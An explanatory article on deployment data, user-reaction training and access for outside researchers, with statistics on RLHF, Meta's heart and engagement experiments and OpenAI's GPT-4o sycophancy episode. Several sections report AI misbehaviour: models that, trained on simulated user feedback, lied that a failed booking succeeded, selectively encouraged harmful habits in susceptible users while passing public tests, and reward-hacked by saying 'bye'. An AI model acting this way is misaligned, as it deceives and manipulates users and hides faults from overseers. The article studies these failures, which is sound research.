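# Access to deployment data for studying how people respond to AI outputs

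## Human reactions to AI outputs and who records them

Deployment data are the records created when people use an AI product: their conversations, their reactions, their later behaviour, and which version of the model each person received. Several methods of AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in people's interests) train a system on people's reactions to its outputs. Deployment data can therefore be used both to train models and to study the effects of that training. The company that runs the product holds nearly all of these data, and outside researchers see a small and uneven part.

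Reactions come from raters and users. Raters, often called labelers or annotators in papers, are paid to compare or score outputs under written guidelines. Users are trying to get something done, and anything they do along the way may become a reaction signal, which is an act the company treats as a judgement of an output. The most obvious signal is a thumbs-up, but a heart emoji, a request for a rewrite or leaving can also count.

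### How a reaction changes a model

A language model first learns to continue text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model, which has had only this first stage of training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, an executive order, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model trained further, partly on human preferences, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

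Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the part of that further training that concerns reactions. Developers show people outputs and collect their judgements. They then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements as scores. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

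*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version of training on human feedback, which OpenAI applied to its GPT-3 model. About forty contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt (nine outputs give 36 pairs), and the training set for the reward model covered some 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the reward model alone scored the outputs. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and optimizing heavily for its scores will produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

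To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. For one comparison the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$L_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the output that the rater chose, $y_r$ the output that the rater rejected, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score, and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the reward model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squashes any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. If both outputs get the same score, the predicted chance of choosing $y_c$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen output leads by 2 points the loss drops to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is about 2.13. Only the gap counts: adding the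 same constant to both scores changes nothing.

Users of a product seldom compare two answers. They see one, and either react or don't, which calls for a different loss:

$$L_{\text{binary}}(\theta) = -\big[s \log p_\theta(x, y) + (1-s)\log\big(1 - p_\theta(x, y)\big)\big]$$

Now $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the single answer shown, and $s$ is 1 if the user gave the reaction in question and 0 if not. The reward model's predicted probability of that reaction is $p_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ is again the model's adjustable numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model this way on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot.

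Comparisons and single reactions are different kinds of data, though their formulas look similar. A comparison holds the prompt fixed, so anything about the prompt that raises both scores cancels out, which can't happen with a single reaction. Han and colleagues noticed that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a model that predicts hearts is partly predicting goodbyes. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and a message without one may come from a user who disliked the answer, liked it and moved on, or never found the button.

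Earlier researchers also had to deal with users who gave no feedback. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a reward model trained on 4,340 dialogues to predict the scores, from 1 to 5, that users of Amazon's Alexa gave. Its developers left out dialogues that users had not scored, and conceded in a footnote that this introduced "a significant bias". This is an example of selection bias, which arises when the people or conversations in a study differ systematically from those the study's claims are about.

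In current products, a user's reaction is normally one of several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, and adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Some companies may use reactions only to evaluate models, not to train them. Lambert notes that this varies by application, and a user who presses the thumbs-up usually can't tell whether it will be used for training.

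### Three meanings of "human feedback"

The phrase "human feedback" conflates a rater's judgement, a user's momentary reaction and the user's later interest. The same answer can do well by one measure and badly by another.

Raters judge responses to questions that other people asked. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues had to infer from a prompt what its writer wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that these inferences could be wrong. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This is decent evidence that the models learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, but it isn't evidence about users, since everyone in the test was a contractor.

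The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters also work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Hiring more raters doesn't remove these problems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a score pooled from many people's comparisons depends on whom the developers sampled and on how the loss function combines the raters' disagreements, so it never recovers a neutral "human preference".

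Users know what they wanted from an answer, and they react to it for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) cites this free feedback, the commercial value of satisfied users and the prospect of personalisation as reasons why companies want to train directly on user reactions. But users react without guidelines, and often before they have found out whether the answer was any good. Some reactions carry hardly any information. Lambert, for example, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him a choice between two answers with nearly the same content. Other reactions are misleading. In the 2024 paper's experiments, which used simulated users (language models playing the human side of a conversation), the models being trained learned manipulative ways of winning approval.

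A user's later interest depends on whether the code ran, whether the advice was sound, and whether the person would still endorse the answer a month later. OpenAI encountered the difference between immediate approval and later interest in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Before release, the model did well in offline evaluation, which uses stored prompts or raters instead of live users, and in an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to different versions of a product. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

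In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, because OpenAI had combined several changes and described its view that user feedback amplified the sycophancy as an early assessment. The episode is better evidence that people can like a model that serves them badly than of which signal caused the problem.

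A company can try to get a better measure of users' later interests by tracking whether they come back. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to other signals partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week. Such activity is engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product, and people can use a product a lot without benefiting from it.

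### The layers of deployment data

The records that could separate these three things come in layers, and access to them differs from layer to layer.

| Layer | Does the company hold it? | Can the user export it? | Does anyone else hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Yes | Yes on personal accounts, except deleted chats | Researchers, for chats that users donate or publish |
| Reaction signals | Yes | Thumbs ratings; other behaviour only so far as text and times reveal it | Researchers, in donated files that keep them |
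| The same user over time | Yes, within one account | Yes, for that user alone | Researchers, for small groups of donors |
| Model version and random assignment | Yes | A model label, but not the design of an experiment | As a rule, no one |
| Outcomes outside the product | Mostly no | No | Often no one; otherwise the user, an employer, a doctor |

The company's copy is so valuable because its different kinds of records can be linked. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on one AI platform, where a user identifier linked account records (including which experimental treatment each person received), time-stamped activity, and transcripts across 9,586 users. An analyst can therefore check whether people who received one version returned more often than people who received another, and can read what they typed in between. However, the average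 user in the sample had only 1.7 sessions and about eleven rounds of chat, so for many people the data cover only a short period of later behaviour.

Users can export some of this data themselves. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people with personal accounts can get a file containing their chat history and "other relevant account data". *ChatGPT Export Format*, an unofficial guide, lists thumbs ratings linked to conversations, and its companion page *Data Models* lists times and a label for the model. The export leaves out chats the user has already deleted. Business and Enterprise workspaces have no self-service export, so much workplace use can't be collected this way. But members of eligible ChatGPT Edu workspaces can request a download of conversation files and metadata for their own accounts, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*.

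In data donation, users export their own histories and give them to researchers, who then usually have to remove information from the files to protect the donors. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected students' ChatGPT histories and kept five fields: a user number, a session title, a session identifier, a time, and the text. It gathered no demographic information so that nobody could trace a conversation to a student. As a result, researchers can't use the data to compare how different kinds of student reacted, and the data also lacks ratings and model labels.

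An individual export cannot really show random assignment. The unofficial guide lists feature flags, which are switches set for an account, and a flag might reflect an experiment. An A/B test works because chance alone decides who receives which version, so a difference between the groups must come from the version or from luck, which has less effect in large groups. But a researcher with one user's flag has no data on the other group and can't be sure that the flag was assigned by chance.

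Deployment data almost never include outcomes outside the product. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The email could be for a phishing scam or for an awkward exchange with an associate who owes money, and the log would look the same in both cases. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the output. Access to the company's logs would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to ask users what happened after the chat.

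### Why chatbots are harder to observe than social media

Outside researchers can study people's reactions more easily on social media, where a public post appears alongside many of its replies and likes. General-purpose chatbots are different because people mostly use them in private, one-on-one exchanges. Nicholas attributes what he calls the "use case information gap" to this difference and to companies' reluctance to share logs even with vetted researchers. The companies' reasons include reputation, competition and privacy. The privacy concern is hard to dismiss given what people type into these systems.

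Chats that users publish by link are the main exception. *ShareChat* (2025) collected such conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT and Grok pages include a time for each turn, ChatGPT pages also identify the model version, and Perplexity pages show how often people viewed and shared the conversation. But someone chose to publish each of these chats, perhaps because it was useful, funny or alarming, while the dull or embarrassing ones stayed private. View counts measure an audience's interest in a conversation rather than the response of the person who took part in it.

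The companies that use people's reactions to shape AI systems hold most of the data on those reactions, and most of the records that might show whether the reactions were a good guide. Which alignment methods need observations from real use, and which can work with raters or simulated users? What evidence do outsiders lose when companies restrict access? In controlled studies, recruited and consenting participants use an AI system in a setting that the researcher designs. How far can these studies replace the lost evidence when their external validity (the degree to which a result from one setting and group holds in another) is in doubt?

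## When an alignment method needs reactions from real use

Training on users' reactions is the only kind of alignment method that needs those reactions by definition. Other methods need realistic prompts or competent judges, which researchers can sometimes find without a company's help. Whether the results also hold for a product depends on conditions that are easy to state but hard to check.

### What each method takes from people

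Training on user reactions takes a lot of live use. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a reply that a user had marked with a heart. Users naturally give about one heart per thousand messages, so a chatbot has to send about 100 million messages to collect that many. A university could pay people to chat and to press a heart whenever they felt like it, but those people would in effect be raters, and the method needs reactions that nobody asked for.

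To train a model on raters' judgements, developers need to show raters the kinds of conversation the finished model will have, but they don't need to know how the original users felt about those conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although Meta had millions of real interactions, it took its main reward from raters, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they found them. Reaction signals played a supporting role because they stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five and ended up relying on two to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up.

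Meta took the conversations themselves from production. Its engineers filtered out identifying details, pruned near-duplicates, capped any one character at 3% of the sample and reserved at least 10% for opening turns. An outsider would need a decent sample of prompts to do the same, and donated and published chats supply part of that. Some weaknesses of rater data are unrelated to access. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against a single rater's label, training on raters' choices barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 59% and 60%. On pairs where three raters agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. Getting three raters per pair costs money but doesn't require access to logs.

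Debate is a method for questions that are too hard for a person to answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and developers train the systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) hypothesizes that arguing as convincingly as possible will produce true, useful answers. Whether it does depends on the judge. A judge who drops a bias once a debater points it out should do better with debate than alone, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will do worse. The essay therefore suggests, only as an intuition, that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it.

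A product's thumbs-up data would be little help in finding that threshold. Researchers need judges they can select and train, and questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. The essay takes its model from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who outdid many professionals for years, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't hold a real debate, the essay proposed that people play the debaters too. An informal trial with a handful of volunteers was enough to expose a flaw in the method. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The organisers let the judge ask questions the next time.

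Experiments with recruited judges can't fully test debate, because experimenters can score a judge only on questions with known answers, and debate is supposed to help with questions that have none. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore asks whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Deployment data wouldn't answer that either. Related oversight methods such as iterated amplification, in which people break hard questions into easier ones, have much the same problem.

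Claims about dependence or wellbeing require data on the same people over time, because a single chat can't show that someone has come to rely on a chatbot. Controlled studies can provide this for short periods. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative answers still affected behaviour after a week, and that people recovered less well after repeated exposure. But habits may take months to form, and a study that pays people to keep chatting creates part of the habit it is meant to measure. The company running the chatbot has long records of people who weren't paid to chat, but it usually has no measure of how they are doing. The best evidence would therefore come from users who agree to answer surveys and link their answers to their chat history.

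### When a controlled result carries over

Suppose a researcher has compared two models in a controlled study and wants to know which one people would prefer in the product. The researcher can sort conversations into types, where a type is a kind of person doing a kind of task, and estimate

$$\hat{P} = \sum_g d_g \, \hat{m}_g$$

Here $g$ runs over the types, $\hat{m}_g$ is the share of type-$g$ conversations in which people in the study preferred the new model, and $d_g$ is the share of real conversations that belong to type $g$. Statisticians call this reweighting. The study's raw average instead weights each type by its share of the study's conversations. This gives the right answer only if those shares match the real ones, if people prefer the new model equally often in every type, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

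For $\hat{P}$ to be right, people of each type have to respond in the study as they do in the product. The study has to include every type that occurs in real use, or the sum will be missing an $\hat{m}_g$. The researcher also has to know the real mix of types.

In an invented example, people prefer a warmer model in 45% of factual chats and 70% of emotional ones. Factual chats make up 90% of the chats in a study but only 60% of those in real use.

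| | Factual chats | Emotional chats | Overall preference for the warmer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, raw average | 90% of chats, 45% prefer it | 10% of chats, 70% prefer it | 47.5% |
| Real use | 60% of chats, 45% prefer it | 40% of chats, 70% prefer it | 55% |
| Study with acted emotional chats, reweighted | 60% of chats, 45% prefer it | 40% of chats, 52% prefer it | 47.8% |

The researcher would advise against the warmer model based on the raw average, even though most users would prefer it. Knowing the real mix of chats would fully correct this error. An approximate figure is enough, because the warmer model comes out ahead once emotional chats exceed 20% of use. A company could settle the question by publishing that the share is "somewhere between 30% and 50%".

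In the bottom row of the table, the study recruited people to act out emotional chats. Because the actors aren't upset, they don't care much about warmth, and they prefer the warmer model only 52% of the time. The researcher now has the right mix of chats but still reaches the wrong verdict. The error is $0.4 \times (70 - 52) = 7.2$ percentage points, and better statistics on the mix won't reduce it. With the actors' figure, the warmer model would seem to lose unless emotional chats made up more than 71% of use.

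The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, Han and colleagues found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are hard kinds of conversation to stage.

Even if a study includes every type of chat, it may have too few of one type for a precise estimate. In a study of 1,000 separate chats with the 90/10 mix, only 100 are emotional, and reweighting makes those 100 count for 40% of the answer. The 55% estimate then has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with 3 points if the researcher had recruited for a 60/40 mix.

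It is also hard to define the types. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, which is a sensible way to cover a wider range of cases. But *When LLMs Manipulate* found that people's susceptibility varied with how an answer invoked authority or urgency, even when the tasks were comparable. A type such as "British user asking about health" may therefore contain situations in which people respond quite differently, and then the mix of situations within the type also matters. Researchers can split the types further, but each split leaves fewer people in each group.

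### What aggregate statistics can and can't repair

If a company publishes the share of its use that comes from each type of task and user, $d_g$, outside researchers can correct a study whose only fault is that it sampled those types in the wrong proportions. They can also use the shares to see whether the study left out a type, but not to learn how people of that type respond.

Published totals could also expose the actors if the company released reaction rates by type and by model version, because readers could then compare the real 70% with the study's 52%. That is a much bigger request, since the company would have to assign versions at random, sort the conversations sensibly and report the results whether or not it liked them. Outsiders would also have to trust the sorting.

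Other gaps remain however many totals a company publishes. Totals don't show separate figures for a group that nobody thought to count. Separate totals for spring and autumn can't show whether the people who gave hearts in spring were lonelier by autumn, unless someone linked the accounts before adding them up and also asked about loneliness. Totals also don't show why people reacted as they did. Somebody has to read the conversations or ask the users to find that out.

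### Why old logs go stale

The formula treats the mix of conversations and people's responses as fixed, but both depend on the model. A user's next message depends on what the model just wrote, so a log partly reflects the old model's behavior. The heart-trained models that Han and colleagues tested produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Old logs are full of users' answers to such questions, many of which the new models would never have prompted.

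People also use different models for different things. If the warmer model in the example drew more emotional chats, raising their share from 40% to 50%, overall preference for it would rise from 55% to 57.5% even if nobody changed their mind.

Nie and colleagues give some idea of how fast data age. They tested a reward model trained on raters' comparisons up to late September 2024. On stored conversations from its latest batch of training data, it picked the raters' preferred reply 72.5% of the time. On three batches from the following three months, its accuracy was 56% to 58%. For conversations that raters held live with the characters, accuracy dropped from 61% to between 50% and 51%, which is about chance.

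Not all of this drop comes from the model changing its own conversations. Over the wider development period, the product gained features such as image generation, and Meta revised some of the questions it put to raters. Nie and colleagues mention both a shift in the data and the difficulty of live conversations as explanations. The old data did no harm. Reward models that also trained on the newer batches did about as well on the September conversations as the original had, but they needed those batches to handle newer conversations. This fits with Meta's finding in a live test that fresh prompts were better for training than old ones.

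A one-off release of deployment data has limited value for outsiders because people's reactions depend on the model they are using. Opening messages should stay representative longest, since users write them before the model has produced anything. A two-year-old log may still be a decent guide to what people ask for, but a poor guide to how they react ten turns into a conversation with a newer model.

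### The case against live reactions as a target

There is a serious case that developers shouldn't train on users' reactions at all, because what people choose in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make this precise for someone scrolling through a feed. The person has a reflective side, whose preferences they treat as the real ones, and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep the person there anyway, with probability $p$ per item. Items are worth $\bar{v}$ on average while the reflective side is still interested and nothing afterwards, and every item costs $W$, the value of doing something else. As long as a visit is worth making, the expected benefit $S$ and the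 expected number of items $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$. If $q = 8/9$ and $p = 0$, the person views nine items on average, wants all of them, and gains 9. If $q$ and $p$ are both 0.8, the person still views nine items on average but wants only five, and gains 1. A company that measures only average session length can't tell the two feeds apart. If it raises $p$ above 0.8 in the second feed, sessions get longer until $p$ passes 5/6. Visits are then no longer worthwhile and the person quits, which would surprise anyone who had been watching engagement rise.

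Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds is theoretical, so it can't show how often engagement is a misleading measure of benefit to a chatbot's users. They prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if nothing in the feed is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. But they argue that a company can't tell from behaviour within a session whether it is in that situation, even if it only wants its users to be happy.

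Reactions from real chatbot users have shown more specific faults. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions, and it gave proper refusals low scores because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. When the researchers gave hearts a small weight in training the chatbot, its helpfulness score fell by 4%, and when they tripled that weight, it fell by 16%. Safety got worse in both versions.

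Worse, training on feedback may reward a model for manipulating whoever is easiest to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Admitting the error earned bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

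In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and only 2% of them gave positive feedback when it encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful habits, but behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

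The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users, so the results concern what training does if such users exist and aren't evidence of how many there are. The models were also small ones from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The paper cited a study of human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as support from real people, but that support has since weakened. A critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports bugs in the study's experimental pipeline and describes them as serious enough to threaten the conclusions, though it gives only partial evidence that fixing them changes the findings. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did involve real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their feedback.

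The basic worry still holds, because it rests on a general difference between users and raters, not on any one experiment. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a great deal about themselves, so a model can learn different tricks for different sorts of users.

Small controlled studies could easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 participants has a 36% chance of including none of them. A sample of 200 would include about four, too few to learn much from.

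### Measuring without training

Data that is unfit for training can still be necessary for measurement. A developer who never trains on thumbs-up ratings may still need to observe real use to find out how the model affects people.

The manipulation experiments support this reply quite strongly. The harmful behaviour appeared only when the conversation contained cues like those in training, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that this is why the public tests missed it. An evaluator looking for it has to check the model's answers in the kind of conversations it was trained on. When those conversations come from users, only the company can run that check, unless it gives someone else access to them.

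Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar separation with surveys. A company gets far too few survey answers to optimise a product, but enough to learn whether satisfaction rises or falls as engagement goes up. If reported benefit rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The company could also ask people how much of their time they regret, which gives an estimate of $p$. But regret would be a terrible training target, because a product could minimise it by discouraging people from visiting at all.

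Measurement requires random assignment and some later outcome for a moderate number of people, which is much less data than training needs. Training on hearts took perhaps 100 million messages. Measurement can also reveal failures that don't show up in training. The twelfth version of Meta's character model won 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations according to the company's own reward model, well above the usual range, but in the live test a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. Meta was measuring engagement, which was also its goal, so the test would have counted the version as a success if it had raised engagement but left people worse off.

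Measuring is also harder to distinguish from training when a company uses a measurement to decide what to release. Han and colleagues recommend their heart-predicting model as a release check, alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This is reasonable for blocking an occasional bad version. But a company that builds ten versions and ships the one that scores highest is optimising for hearts, only more slowly than by training. Even if the ten were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the winner would score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The evidence that the heart model predicts live reactions came from models that nobody had trained for hearts, so its predictions may not hold up once developers start selecting versions for high scores.

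A measurement of users' reactions stays trustworthy only as long as developers don't use it to decide how to change the model, or at least if it uses data other than the training signal, such as a survey or a follow-up months later. This is hard for a company with a release date. Independent researchers have no model to release, so they can keep asking users the same questions while the company changes the product.

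## Experiments companies run on their own users

Only a company can randomly assign model versions to people who are using its product for their own reasons. Companies publish little of what they learn this way. Meta has described two such programmes in detail, one that trained its chatbot to earn heart reactions and one that trained its AI characters to raise engagement. OpenAI has explained how a sycophantic update to GPT-4o got through its tests.

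### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model, which predicts hearts, could forecast live results. They had ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the reward model's average score for each version with the change in how often users gave hearts during that version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. That is strong, but ten points is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and successive versions of one chatbot aren't independent. The published graph has no numbers on its axes, so readers can't see whether the versions differed by 1% or by 50%.

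The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training pushed it towards the one with the highest score. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
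|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

In absolute terms, the aggressive version earned about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000, and the moderate one about 1,097.

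Meta randomised users, but the intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent. Someone who likes giving hearts will give several, so a million prompts from repeat users carry less information than a million prompts from a million people. The standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per user and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's reactions are. If users sent 20 prompts each, a $\rho$ of 0.009 would widen the interval for the moderate version's 9.7% result enough to include zero, so that result is provisional. The interval for the aggressive version's 28% result would still exclude zero if the variance were nine times larger.

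The test also gives some evidence on whether the reward model's forecasts remain accurate once developers train for high scores. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both live gains were smaller than these forecasts. A shortfall would be expected if training had exploited some of the reward model's mistakes, but the intervals are wide enough that the true gains may have matched the forecasts.

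The most visible mistake was that the aggressive version said "bye" whether or not the chat was over. It learned this from training data in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. When a user typed gibberish, it replied turn after turn by wishing them a fantastic rest of the day. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Han and colleagues classify the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking, though in one of their examples it answers a greeting with a farewell.

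But goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. If saying "bye" really doubles the chance of a heart, then saying it in an extra 2.1% of replies adds about 2% to total hearts, which leaves about 26 of the 28 points unexplained. Replies didn't get longer, and Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks.

The published falls in helpfulness of 4% and 16% are hard to interpret because they are percentages of a reward model's score, which has no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would turn the 16% into about 2% without changing the replies. The gap between scores is more informative. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The aggressive version was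 worse, but most people comparing two replies would struggle to notice the difference.

The aggressive version increased hearts too little to suggest much change in how many users returned. Users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The aggressive version raised the overall heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts caused people to return, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report how many users returned in each arm.

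### How large an outside study would have to be

Suppose a university wanted to repeat Meta's comparison with volunteers. The number of prompts it needs in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the heart rate of the old version and $p_2$ that of the new one. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

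With Meta's base rate, $p_1 = 0.001$. A 9.7% rise makes $p_2 = 0.001097$, so the bracket is about 0.0021 and the squared difference is about $9.4 \times 10^{-9}$. Detecting that rise requires about 1.75 million prompts per arm. A 28% rise makes $p_2 = 0.00128$ and requires about 228,000 prompts per arm. Both figures assume independent prompts, so the true requirements are higher.

Even Meta's test was small by this standard. With a million prompts per arm, a true rise of 9.7% would reach significance only about 56% of the time. When an underpowered test produces a significant result, the estimate tends to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

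A controlled study of 1,000 people who each send 20 prompts would collect 20,000 prompts and, on average, about 20 hearts. If half the volunteers used the aggressive version, the researcher would expect 10 hearts in one group and 13 in the other, with about a 9% chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power would take about 11,400 people per arm to detect the 28% rise and 87,000 to detect the 9.7% rise. Few universities could pay for that, and the volunteers would also have to react as if nobody were studying them.

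The researcher could use far fewer resources by asking every volunteer for a judgement. If each of the 1,000 volunteers compares one pair of replies, the study has 80% power to detect a preference of about 54% to 46%. Because everyone answers, the researcher also doesn't have to guess what a missing response means.

Asking people which reply is better measures something different from counting hearts. Users give a heart when they feel moved to react, often at the end of a chat, whereas a person asked to pick the better reply has to think about it and may not care how warmly the chatbot said goodbye. The same version could win on one measure and lose on the other without either being wrong. Collecting a judgement from every participant therefore can't confirm or refute Meta's 28%, though for many purposes the results are more useful.

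### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

The CharacterFlywheel programme ran for longer and aimed at engagement itself. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test for each of the eight post-launch versions, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

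Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, and engagement depth is the total activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The two win rates in the table measure how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's, first on conversations from Meta's internal testing and then on conversations from real users. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

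| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal conversations | Win rate, user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 57.3% | 68.1% |
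| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, but their figures show six, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Only four versions raised both by more than chance would easily explain. This is still a good record for a process that started from raters' opinions about which replies were engaging.

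Some of the gains came from images rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation, which increased breadth by 1.7% in a separate test against a text-only model, nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10, the characters began to offer pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement. Someone who saw only the headline figures might attribute these gains to the training method.

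Depth can also mislead, because it counts only active users. If 100 people send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts 10 more people who send 2 each, depth drops by 8% even though nobody sends fewer messages than before. Depth can also rise because a version drives away its most casual users. Breadth helps to tell these cases apart, but a reader would need the raw counts to be sure.
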